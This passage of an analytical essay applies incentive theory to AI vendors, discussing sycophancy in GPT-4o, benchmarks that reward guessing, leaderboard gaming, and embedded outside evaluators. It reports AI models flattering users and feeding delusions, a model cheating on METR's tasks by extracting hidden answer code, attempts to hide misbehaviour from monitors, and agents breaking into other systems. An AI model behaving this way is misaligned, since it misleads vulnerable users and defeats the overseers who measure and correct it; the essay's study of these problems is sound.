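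This history suggests that a strong reward for usage may change whom a vendor hires, and therefore how much it cares about unrewarded work. But OpenAI would have needed many new staff with consumer-product experience anyway, because it suddenly had a very popular consumer product.

In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, so the study does not show that heavy use harmed them, but it does show that high usage is a poor sign of well-being. This gives reason to doubt OpenAI's view that return visits are a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

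A trial's average result can also hide serious harm to a few people. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. If a new version worsened the symptoms of all seven and pleased everyone else slightly more, its average rating would rise.

Some of this harm appeared much later than the public complaints about flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT, or which version of the model contributed most.

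Users also disagree about flattery. People in the trial liked the April update, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it as soon as it came out. When OpenAI made the less validating GPT-5 the default in August 2025, other users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Better measurement would help users who mistake flattery for honest praise, but not those who recognise it and want it.

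The evidence from OpenAI's later actions is mixed. In May 2025, it promised to treat faults such as deception as reasons to block a release, even when a user trial went well. GPT-5's responses challenged delusional thinking, and outside researchers found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. An October update improved its responses to people in distress.

That same month, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year's end. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot. As the multitask argument predicts, OpenAI pursued usage harder when competition increased. The argument also predicts that OpenAI would do less alignment work than it otherwise would have, but the October safety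 update shows that at least some of that work continued.

### Why guessing pays on benchmarks

Benchmarks can reward dishonesty even if nobody games them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability q of being right therefore averages q points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

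A penalty for errors can remove this reward. Suppose a wrong answer costs p/(1 − p) points, where p is the confidence the benchmark's designer wants a model to have before it answers. The average score from guessing is then

q − (1 − q) × p/(1 − p) = (q − p)/(1 − p)

This is positive only if q is greater than p. Answering "I don't know" always scores zero, so guessing gives a higher average score only when the model is more confident than the designer requires. The table shows the average score from answering at several levels of confidence.

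| Chance of being right | No penalty (p = 0) | Penalty 1 (p = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (p = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for p = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and software repair. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

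Adding one test of hallucination would do little to reduce the incentive to guess. Suppose a model is unsure about 10% of the questions on each of ten equally weighted benchmarks, and would guess a quarter of those correctly. If it abstains instead, it loses 2.5 points out of 100 on each of nine ordinary benchmarks and gains 5 points on the tenth, which deducts a point for every error. Its average falls by 1.75 points. The tenth benchmark would need 4.5 times the weight of each of the others before abstaining stopped lowering the average.

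Honesty and measured performance conflict here even if the vendor has unlimited staff and computers, because a model cannot both guess and abstain on the same question. The conflict matters only when the model does not know the answer, so a vendor that taught its model more facts would raise its score and reduce its errors.

Grading also cannot explain why models start making such errors. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining produces some errors even if all the text is true, because a model cannot infer an arbitrary fact from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining. They use benchmarks to explain why later training doesn't stop models from guessing.

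A headline score can leave out a lot about a model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example in the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The older model is slightly more accurate but makes almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the newer model scores far higher than the older one, though it would have scored higher by never answering. This doesn't show that it misjudged its confidence, because nothing in the published figures indicates that it was told of a penalty.

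OpenAI released the newer model even though it scored lower on accuracy, so the reward for guessing did not fully determine what the company did. But accuracy fell by only two points on one test, and OpenAI could advertise the fall in errors. Kalai and colleagues prove what a model should do to maximise its score, but they do not show how hard vendors try to maximise it. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in blaming benchmark designers for its models' errors.

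### Private testing on a leaderboard

Vendors have put effort into user-preference leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* analysed two million Chatbot Arena comparisons of 243 models and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 in early 2025. Developers usually finish with several candidate models anyway, so the number of variants does not measure how much extra work went into the leaderboard.

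Testing many variants and releasing the best can raise a published score through luck alone. If 27 variants are equally good and random error typically moves each one's rating by 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. To test this effect, researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

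LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error of the two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but a vendor that can discard its lower scores benefits from ordinary noise. LMArena's stronger reply is that the advantage, which it estimates at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, falls towards zero as new votes arrive.

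The other source of gain is a real difference between variants. When the researchers entered two versions of a larger model, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. If voters truly prefer one version, new votes will not remove its advantage.

The two sides' simulations partly reflect this distinction. The researchers simulated variants of differing quality and reported gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, simulated identical variants and found about a tenth of the claimed effect. It also objects that the size of the researchers' gains depends entirely on how much they assumed the variants would differ.

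LMArena considers it good if private testing helps vendors find their best model. That is reasonable if votes reflect what buyers value. But if voters favour flattery or an attractive style, private testing helps vendors find the variant that best exploits this preference. New votes remove noise but don't correct for the preference, which is a form of distortion in Baker's model.

In a further objection to LMArena's first public response, Willison, a software developer and blogger, argues that letting vendors hide the scores of their rejected variants gives them an incentive to game the ranking and deprives the public of information about how well they build models.

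LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any vendor may test several variants, and that it helped Cohere test nine. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, while LMArena depends on vendors' willingness to take part. LMArena's September 2025 policy still lets vendors test several variants privately. If a vendor then releases one, that variant's score is preliminary until it receives enough new votes.

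In April 2025, Meta's Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, but users found it less impressive than its rank suggested. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". If it did, this is the clearest sign of effort aimed at votes. Any work specific to that version was close to pure gaming, because it raised the score without improving the product buyers got.

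*The Leaderboard Illusion* also describes an experiment on how training for the leaderboard affects a model's other abilities. The researchers trained three copies of a small model for the same number of steps, but varied the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. The remaining examples covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and other languages.

| Share of Arena examples | Wins against a rival model on Arena-style questions | Score on MMLU exam questions |
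|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena examples more than doubled the win rate. General knowledge fell slightly, but by less when Arena examples made up 70% of the training data than when they made up 30%, so there is little sign that Arena training displaced it. LMArena points out that an AI model judged the wins on a fixed set of 500 questions, whereas people vote on the real leaderboard. Neither test measured an alignment property, which is a more important limitation for the multitask argument. The experiment shows that a vendor can raise a leaderboard-style score without much improvement elsewhere, but not whether honesty would suffer.

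### A score that depends on cheating

Cheating can make a benchmark score almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used software tasks and counted exploiting a bug in the test or breaking a task's rules as cheating. For instance, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

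| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest equals almost seven working weeks.

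Under METR's usual rule, cheating adds nothing to a model's score, and it lowers the score if the model could have solved the task honestly. OpenAI would have gained more from this test by training the model not to cheat, so the cheating does not show that OpenAI neglected honesty because buyers reward high scores. The habit may instead come from training tasks that rewarded passing a test by any means, though METR does not establish its cause. METR also believes that the wording of a task and the surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

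METR found signs of alignment work by OpenAI that did not count toward the score. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, so that training would be less likely to teach the model to conceal its intentions. OpenAI also monitored the model's use inside the company and told METR about incidents, including attempts to hide misbehaviour. A vendor that cared only about appearances would have had reason to train on the chain of thought and to avoid finding or reporting incidents.

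METR would not necessarily be reassured if it detected less cheating in the next model, because the model might have become more honest or might have learned to avoid detection. A buyer who rewarded only low rates of detected cheating would encourage both.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

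### Releasing first

Buyers can observe a release date more easily than any score, and a vendor that releases early can win customers before its rivals respond, though its lead can be brief. On 14 November 2024, a Google model reached the top of Chatbot Arena. An OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took first place a day later.

Such rapid changes do not prove that vendors shortened their safety tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* infers that vendors had several variants ready at once, since a week is too little time to build a new model. A vendor could have tested all of them for months and still released one within days of a rival's release.

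The GPT-4o case is better evidence that rushing a release can do harm. OpenAI was already developing tests for sycophancy, and a delay would have given it time to finish them. After the rollback, OpenAI promised changes that would slow some releases, including an optional early trial for users willing to give detailed feedback.

Speed also helped OpenAI limit the damage. It monitored the update for two days, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. A vendor that can withdraw a faulty model this quickly has less need to find every fault beforehand, and OpenAI argues that real use reveals subtle problems that tests miss. But a quick rollback is enough only when people notice the fault quickly and it causes no lasting harm. Users mocked the flattery within days, but the rollback did not help people who had spent months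 in conversations that fed their delusions.

Testing time is an imperfect measure of alignment effort, because a vendor could halve it by automating its tests or double it while checking only the risks it already knows about. A more informative test of the multitask argument would compare similar models that one vendor released before and after its rivals caught up. The argument would gain support if the vendor checked for fewer faults when rivals were close and better tools did not explain the change.

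### Why a vendor might pause

Vendors have also given up speed. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026, and Anthropic froze changes to practice tasks for a month. These decisions seem to contradict the theory if buyers reward speed.

A pause is more likely to be worthwhile if lost customers return quickly. In the earlier market example, a one-point lead wins 50,000 customers worth $100 a year each. Suppose a two-week pause puts one vendor three points behind, and it loses 150,000 customers who together are worth $15 million a year. If they all return when the vendor catches up two weeks later, the pause costs about $0.6 million. If they stay away for a year, it costs $15 million.

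Suppose the pause reduces the chance of a serious incident from 5% to 2%, and such an incident would cost the vendor $200 million in lost business and compensation. The expected saving is $6 million.

| Share of the incident's cost the vendor bears | Expected saving | Pause pays if customers return at once? | Pause pays if customers stay away for a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $6 million | Yes | No |
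| One tenth | $0.6 million | Roughly breaks even | No |

A vendor is therefore more likely to pause when others can trace an incident to it and when its customers are slow to leave or quick to return. It would also lose fewer customers if its rivals paused at the same time. The pauses of 2026 fit the first of these conditions, because both companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems that year, and the victims of a break-in can hold a vendor responsible.

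Anthropic's freeze is harder to explain this way. Customers could not see which of its practice tasks let a model cheat, and the company began its wider effort in early April, almost five months before publishing an account of it. Its leaders may have cared about the problem whether or not anyone would find out, which the theory allows for. They may also have acted out of self-interest, because broken practice tasks make training less productive. Or they may have expected an eventual failure to become public.

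The theory is therefore consistent with both a rushed release and a long pause, so either one is weak evidence for it. A better test is which faults lead vendors to pause. If market rewards determine this, we would expect vendors to pause for faults that outsiders could trace to them, but not for equally serious faults that outsiders would never discover. We would also expect them to be less willing to pause when a rival is close behind. If a vendor repeatedly delayed profitable releases over hidden faults, that would be evidence that conviction or law, not the market, determined how much alignment work it did.

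OpenAI's choices in October 2025 and August 2026 are hard to compare in this way. In October it pursued more daily users when competitors threatened its position, and the following August it paused training after a conspicuous failure. These were different kinds of choices, and the company, its models and its legal risks all changed in the ten months between them. The security and monitoring work OpenAI did during the pause can also prevent another break-in without making a model more honest with its users.

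## Remedies that improve the measurement

A buyer that can measure alignment, even roughly, can reward it alongside performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the best rewards when every task has its own measure:

α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′

Here α is a list of rewards, one for each task, and B′ lists what one more unit of each task is worth to the buyer. [Cᵢⱼ] is the matrix that contains C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂, Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurement errors, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the buyer measures performance perfectly and alignment with an error of variance σ². The formula then gives a reward for alignment and a reward for performance:

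α₂ = B₂ / (1 + rσ²C₂₂)

α₁ = B₁ − (B₂ − α₂)·C₁₂/C₂₂

The alignment reward α₂ follows the single-task rule, so it shrinks as the measure gets noisier. The performance reward α₁ is below B₁ because each unit of performance work still displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of alignment work. Each displaced unit reduces the two parties' combined payoff by B₂ − α₂, since the buyer loses B₂ and the vendor saves α₂, the cost of its last unit of alignment work.

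### Two measures in the worked example

The table applies these formulas to the first version of the worked example, in which the tasks are substitutes in cost and the vendor values alignment work at 0.8 per unit.

| Risk-weighted noise rσ² | Reward for performance α₁ | Reward for alignment α₂ | Performance work | Alignment work | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no usable measure) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
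| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 1.73 | 1.63 |

As the alignment measure improves, the buyer should reward both performance and alignment more strongly. A buyer who cannot measure alignment can protect it only by paying less for performance, which is no longer necessary once the buyer can reward alignment directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who use piece rates often monitor quality carefully as well.

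Performance work stays at 0.13 throughout, although its reward, α₁, doubles. On its own, the higher reward for alignment would reduce performance work, but with this cost function the rise in α₁ exactly offsets that reduction. If the tasks were complements, better measurement would instead lower the best α₁ from 1.5 to 1, because the buyer would no longer need to encourage alignment indirectly by rewarding performance.

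A slightly better measure may achieve nothing if the vendor does no alignment work without pay. The buyer then does best to ignore alignment and pay the full value of performance unless rσ² is below 0.5. Above that level, the risk and the lost performance work outweigh the value of the extra alignment work.

In a market nobody chooses α₁ and α₂, but a credible alignment score can create a reward for alignment if customers respond to it. With α₁ at 1 and no reward for alignment, the vendor did 0.40 units of alignment work. If a new score earned the vendor 0.5 per unit, it would do 1.07 units. Noise matters here even if a large vendor doesn't mind risk, because customers who know that a score is unreliable will respond to it less. If the score were perfect and customers paid the full value of alignment, the market's α₁ of 1 would be right instead of twice as high as it should be.

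### If the vendor can game the new measure

Suppose the alignment measure has no noise, but the vendor can also raise it by gaming, for example by training the model on the test's scenarios. Each unit of gaming effort adds γ points but creates no value, and b units cost the vendor ½b². The vendor therefore chooses b = γα₂ and wastes ½γ²α₂².

The risk premium on a noisy measure is ½rσ²α₂², so gaming affects the best rewards exactly as noise does, with γ² in place of rσ². Holmstrom and Milgrom mention this equivalence in a footnote.

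| Points per unit of gaming γ | Best α₂ | Alignment work | Points from gaming | Alignment score | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.50 | 1.73 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.73 | 1.23 |

The alignment score is the same in every row, but the real work falls by almost half. A buyer who saw only the score could not tell which row described its vendor.

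A buyer who wrongly believed that nobody could game the score would set both rewards at 1. With γ at 1, the wasted effort would cancel the benefit of the new measure, leaving a surplus of 1.13, and with γ at 2 the surplus would be negative. Running the test more often would reduce noise but not gaming, so an evaluator has to make gaming harder by changing the scenarios or examining how the vendor trained the model.

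### Choosing what to measure first

Holmstrom and Milgrom take the quality of each measure as given, but Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, let the principal choose it. The principal has detailed data on an agent's work and pays to sort it into ratings, paying more for ratings that carry more information. If the principal wants high effort on every task, it should spend most on assessing the task that the agent is most tempted to shirk.

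Li and Yang's example is a cashier who scans items and is supposed to be warm to customers. Her shop buys better scanners, which record her speed and accuracy more precisely. In a simulation, this made her more afraid to neglect scanning and less afraid to be cold, so the shop did better to make less use of the scanner data and shift its spending towards customer feedback. Li and Yang tried only one set of costs and two ratings, and they suggest testing the prediction by giving better scanners to randomly chosen stores.

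For AI, the result suggests that an evaluator with a limited budget should not start with another coding benchmark. Buyers can already judge coding fairly well, so vendors have little temptation to neglect it. Vendors are probably more tempted to neglect faults that customers rarely see, such as resistance to shutdown. But the evaluator should also consider how much harm each fault could do, because a fault that vendors readily neglect may do little.

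Further tests of the same property bring diminishing returns. If one audit has a risk-weighted noise of 4, n independent audits reduce it to 4/n. In the worked example, one audit raises the surplus by 0.10, two by 0.17 and four by 0.25. These gains assume that the audits' errors are independent, but four auditors who use the same staged scenarios may miss the same problems.

### Hiding the weights

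An evaluator can also make gaming harder by keeping part of the scheme secret. In 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict the questions. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) cites him along with a modern case of the opposite policy, in which *U.S. News* published the exact weights in its American law school ranking. Some schools cut their full-time enrolment to raise median test scores or created jobs for their own graduates.

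Ederer and colleagues model an agent with two tasks who knows which one he finds easier, while the principal doesn't. The principal wants balanced effort on both. If she publishes the weight each task carries in his pay, the agent favours the one he finds easier, and no published linear scheme, or menu of such schemes, gets both types of agent to work on both tasks. She can instead announce two possible sets of weights and pick one at random.

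Suppose an agent has four hours, and a coin toss will decide which task pays $3 an hour and which pays $1. He earns either $12 or $4 if he spends all four hours on one task, and $8 for certain if he divides them equally. The average is $8 either way, so an agent who dislikes risk has a reason to balance his effort.

An agent who doesn't mind risk has no such reason to split effort between tasks and will do the easier one. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published scheme beats the hidden one when the agent is not risk-averse enough, when he has no private knowledge of his costs, or when the principal does not value balance between the tasks enough. The hidden scheme does best when the agent only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk. Hiding the weights of a benchmark may therefore have little effect on a large AI company, which can probably tolerate an unlucky score.

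### Hiding the tests

Secrecy about which tasks will appear can work even on a vendor that doesn't mind risk. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and a developer who may know others. The developer trains a model to maximise its expected score, while the evaluator wants good average performance across all the tasks, weighted by importance.

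Their impossibility result shows that no fixed, published test can guarantee the best model for society if the evaluator does not know every important task, whatever the scoring rule. The proof adds a missing task that matters more than all the others combined, and on which the best model does not maximise the published score. The result does not show that every published test does serious harm. If performance on the missing task improves along with performance on the tested ones, the loss may be small.

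Truong and colleagues propose drawing one task at random from the evaluator's private collection after the developer has chosen its model. The developer then prepares for every task in proportion to how likely it thinks the task is to appear. Society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4B × TV(μ, π̃)

where μ lists the true importance of each task, π̃ lists the developer's beliefs about what the evaluator will test, and B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to any task's score. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. If coding and honesty matter equally but the developer thinks the chance of a coding test is 60%, TV is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4B. At 75%, TV is 0.25 and the bound is B. It then says nothing, because no loss can exceed B.

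For alignment, the result depends on what the vendor knows and believes. A vendor that knows its agent conceals failed work will try to fix this if it thinks the evaluator may test for it. This holds even if the evaluator has no such test, so secrecy can protect a property the evaluator has never thought of. But secrecy does not help with a fault the vendor has not noticed or is sure nobody can test for. A model that recognises tests would also weaken the incentive, because the vendor could do well on a surprise test without improving the model's ordinary behaviour.

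### How secrecy wears off

A score based on a single random task is too noisy for a leaderboard. Averaging k tasks divides the variance by about k, but if the evaluator reveals the tasks after each round, developers learn what it tends to test. Truong and colleagues bound the resulting loss after t rounds at

4B × kt / (kt + |F|)

where |F| is the number of tasks that matter. With 10,000 such tasks and ten drawn each week, the bound after a year is about 0.2B. With 100 drawn each week it exceeds B and no longer limits the loss. The formula gives the developer's initial, correct beliefs as much weight as |F| observed tasks. The starting beliefs as printed in the paper would carry the weight of only one observation, and the bound would then weaken much faster.

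Replacing used questions with similar ones does not solve this problem, because developers learn the pattern as well as the questions. The evaluator has to keep finding kinds of tasks it has missed. Truong and colleagues suggest looking for them in users' reports of failures and in audits of coverage. If the evaluator corrects its selection of tasks faster than developers learn it, the loss can rise at first and then fall.

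They illustrated this with a simulation based on how 48 AI systems performed on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark. They fitted eight underlying skills to the results and built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew 90 of the tasks, which covered only four of the eight skills.

- In a single round, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had sampled enough tasks came close to the best outcome for society when the test was random. With a published test, it improved only the skills the evaluator knew about.
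- Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round.
- With correction, the loss peaked and then declined. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely correcting the selection, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

No real developer took part in the simulation. It also gave each model a fixed capacity, so, like Wang and Huang's proof, it assumes that tasks compete. Evaluators may also be unable to correct their tests quickly. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. If a test is private, the public has to trust results that it cannot check.

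### Ratings that withhold information

An evaluator might also publish less than it knows. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) considers an intermediary who sees a noisy score and commits in advance to a rule for turning it into a public rating. Buyers know the rule and pay what they expect the product to be worth. The seller can raise the score through real work or through gaming, which the paper calls window dressing.

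A single principal can discourage gaming by weakening the reward across the whole range of scores. A rating agency can't do this when the market sets the reward, but it can remove the reward for improvement within part of the range. If every model that scores above 80 gets the same top grade, a vendor gains no customers by raising its score from 90 to 91.

Saeedi and Shourideh find conditions under which the best rating groups either the highest or the lowest scores and reveals the rest. Suppose window dressing is an easier way to raise the average score than real work. The agency should group the high scores if window dressing also makes scores more erratic than real work does, relative to the points it adds. This might happen if a trick either makes a model pass an entire test or fails completely. The agency should group the low scores if window dressing adds a steady number of points while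 the results of real work vary. Both recommendations reverse if real work is the easier way to raise the average.

Grouping scores helps only if some parts of the score range reveal more about gaming than others. If real work and gaming both simply add points, a high score looks the same whichever produced it, so no grouping can discourage gaming without also discouraging real work.

Grades also create boundaries, and a vendor just below the top grade may gain a lot from one more point. In the model, noise prevents the seller from aiming exactly at a boundary, but an AI vendor that can test many variants privately and submit the best one can aim much more accurately. Grading also requires the agency to be the buyers' main source of information, but AI vendors often publish their own raw scores and could keep doing so.

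### Who writes the tests

All these schemes need someone to keep writing good tests. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that progress makes old benchmark questions useless, because a question distinguishes between leading models only if its difficulty is close to what they can manage. Replacement questions cost more and require increasingly rare experts to write.

Like the vendor in Tsoy's model, a private producer of evaluations will spend too little on them because it receives only part of the value it creates. Esposito and Zhang recommend public or quasi-public funding, independent governance, and keeping the questions secret while making the procedures public. Outsiders could then check how an evaluator chooses questions and marks answers without seeing the questions.

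AI vendors have the money and expertise to fill the gap. Truong and colleagues cite OpenAI's investment in developing FrontierMath and FrontierScience, two benchmarks for advanced work, as evidence that developers know a lot about measuring new capabilities, and random testing requires that knowledge. But a vendor that helps design a test also learns what the evaluator does not cover. Its beliefs about the test then become accurate, and it no longer has a reason to prepare for anything else. A vendor could safely share knowledge of faults it has found, provided someone else chose which of them to test and when.

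### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six staff from METR had started work there. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the six have desks and can use most of the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. They cannot see customer data, privileged legal communications or, in general, the models' architecture.

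On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether monitoring the models' reasoning would reveal it.

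Inside access could reduce distortion as well as noise. An evaluator who reads the training data can find tasks that reward cheating, even if the finished model behaves perfectly in tests. Such access matters because outside tests are weak evidence. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

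Apollo's topics also fit Li and Yang's rule fairly well, since customers would rarely notice a model that worked against its developer's intentions. But the vendor has a say in the scope and has reason to prefer topics where it expects to do well. If the topics are fixed and known in advance, the vendor can prepare for them as it would for a published benchmark. Evaluators with broad access could prevent this by choosing late, and without notice, which training runs or internal records to examine.

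Buyers can reward only what they learn, so the rules on publication matter as much as evaluators' access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

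The companies did not offer such terms from the start. People familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, but told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. In the ratings that Saeedi and Shourideh recommend, the intermediary commits to a rule before seeing the score. A company that approves reports can instead decide after reading them, and it gains most from withholding the least favorable ones.

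An evaluator is also an agent, and its client may reward it for leniency. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies were already business partners, as *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide notes. A group of evaluators has opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. An evaluator that hopes for more business from a client has a reason to look less hard, and the public can't observe its effort.

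Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed that characterisation. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear being dismissed too may tell evaluators less, which would make the evaluators' measure noisier.

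Mandatory audits could remove some of these weaknesses. The companies' current commitments are voluntary, so a vendor that expects a bad report can offer less access or choose a friendlier evaluator. If a law applied the same audit to every vendor, and someone other than the vendor selected and paid the auditors, buyers could compare the results and a vendor could not avoid a bad report by declining to take part. But a law that listed every test in detail would in effect be a published benchmark with penalties, and vendors would have little reason to work on anything missing from the list. It would be better for the law to set the auditors' right of access and the rules on publication, and to let the auditors keep changing what they look for.

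## Remedies that change rewards, jobs and liability

A buyer who cannot measure alignment can still protect it by rewarding performance less. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a principal can also forbid some activities, split the tasks between two people, or change who owns the results. These remedies have counterparts in AI, though no buyer has as much authority over a vendor as an employer has over a worker.

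### Buying less on scores

In the worked example, the market sets α at 1, but the best value is 0.5. No single customer can lower α, but a large group could. Governments and big companies might adopt a joint procurement rule that treats all models above a certain score as equally capable, and choose among them on other grounds. A vendor already above that score would not win any more of these customers by scoring higher.

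If the group made up 30% of the market, α would fall from 1 to 0.7. Alignment work would rise from 0.40 to 0.60 units and the surplus from 0.96 to 1.10. Half the market would have to join to bring α down to 0.5. Members would sometimes have to pass over the best-performing model. Customers outside the group would benefit from the extra alignment work without making that sacrifice, so each member would have a reason to leave.

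### Agreements to slow down

Vendors could also agree among themselves to compete less on speed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why each finds it hard to slow down alone. In the earlier example, a two-week pause saves a vendor $6 million in expected incident costs, but if its rival keeps going, the vendor loses $15 million worth of customers to it. If both pause, neither loses customers.

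| | Rival pauses | Rival keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pauses | +$6 million | −$9 million |
| Vendor keeps going | +$15 million | 0 |

Each vendor does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both paused. A penalty of more than $9 million for continuing would make pausing the better choice for each. If an enforcer caught only 30% of violations, the penalty would have to exceed $30 million.

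In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The statement called for an international effort to develop technical and governance tools, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so the statement did not change vendors' rewards. But without a way to detect violations, nobody could enforce the penalty in the example.

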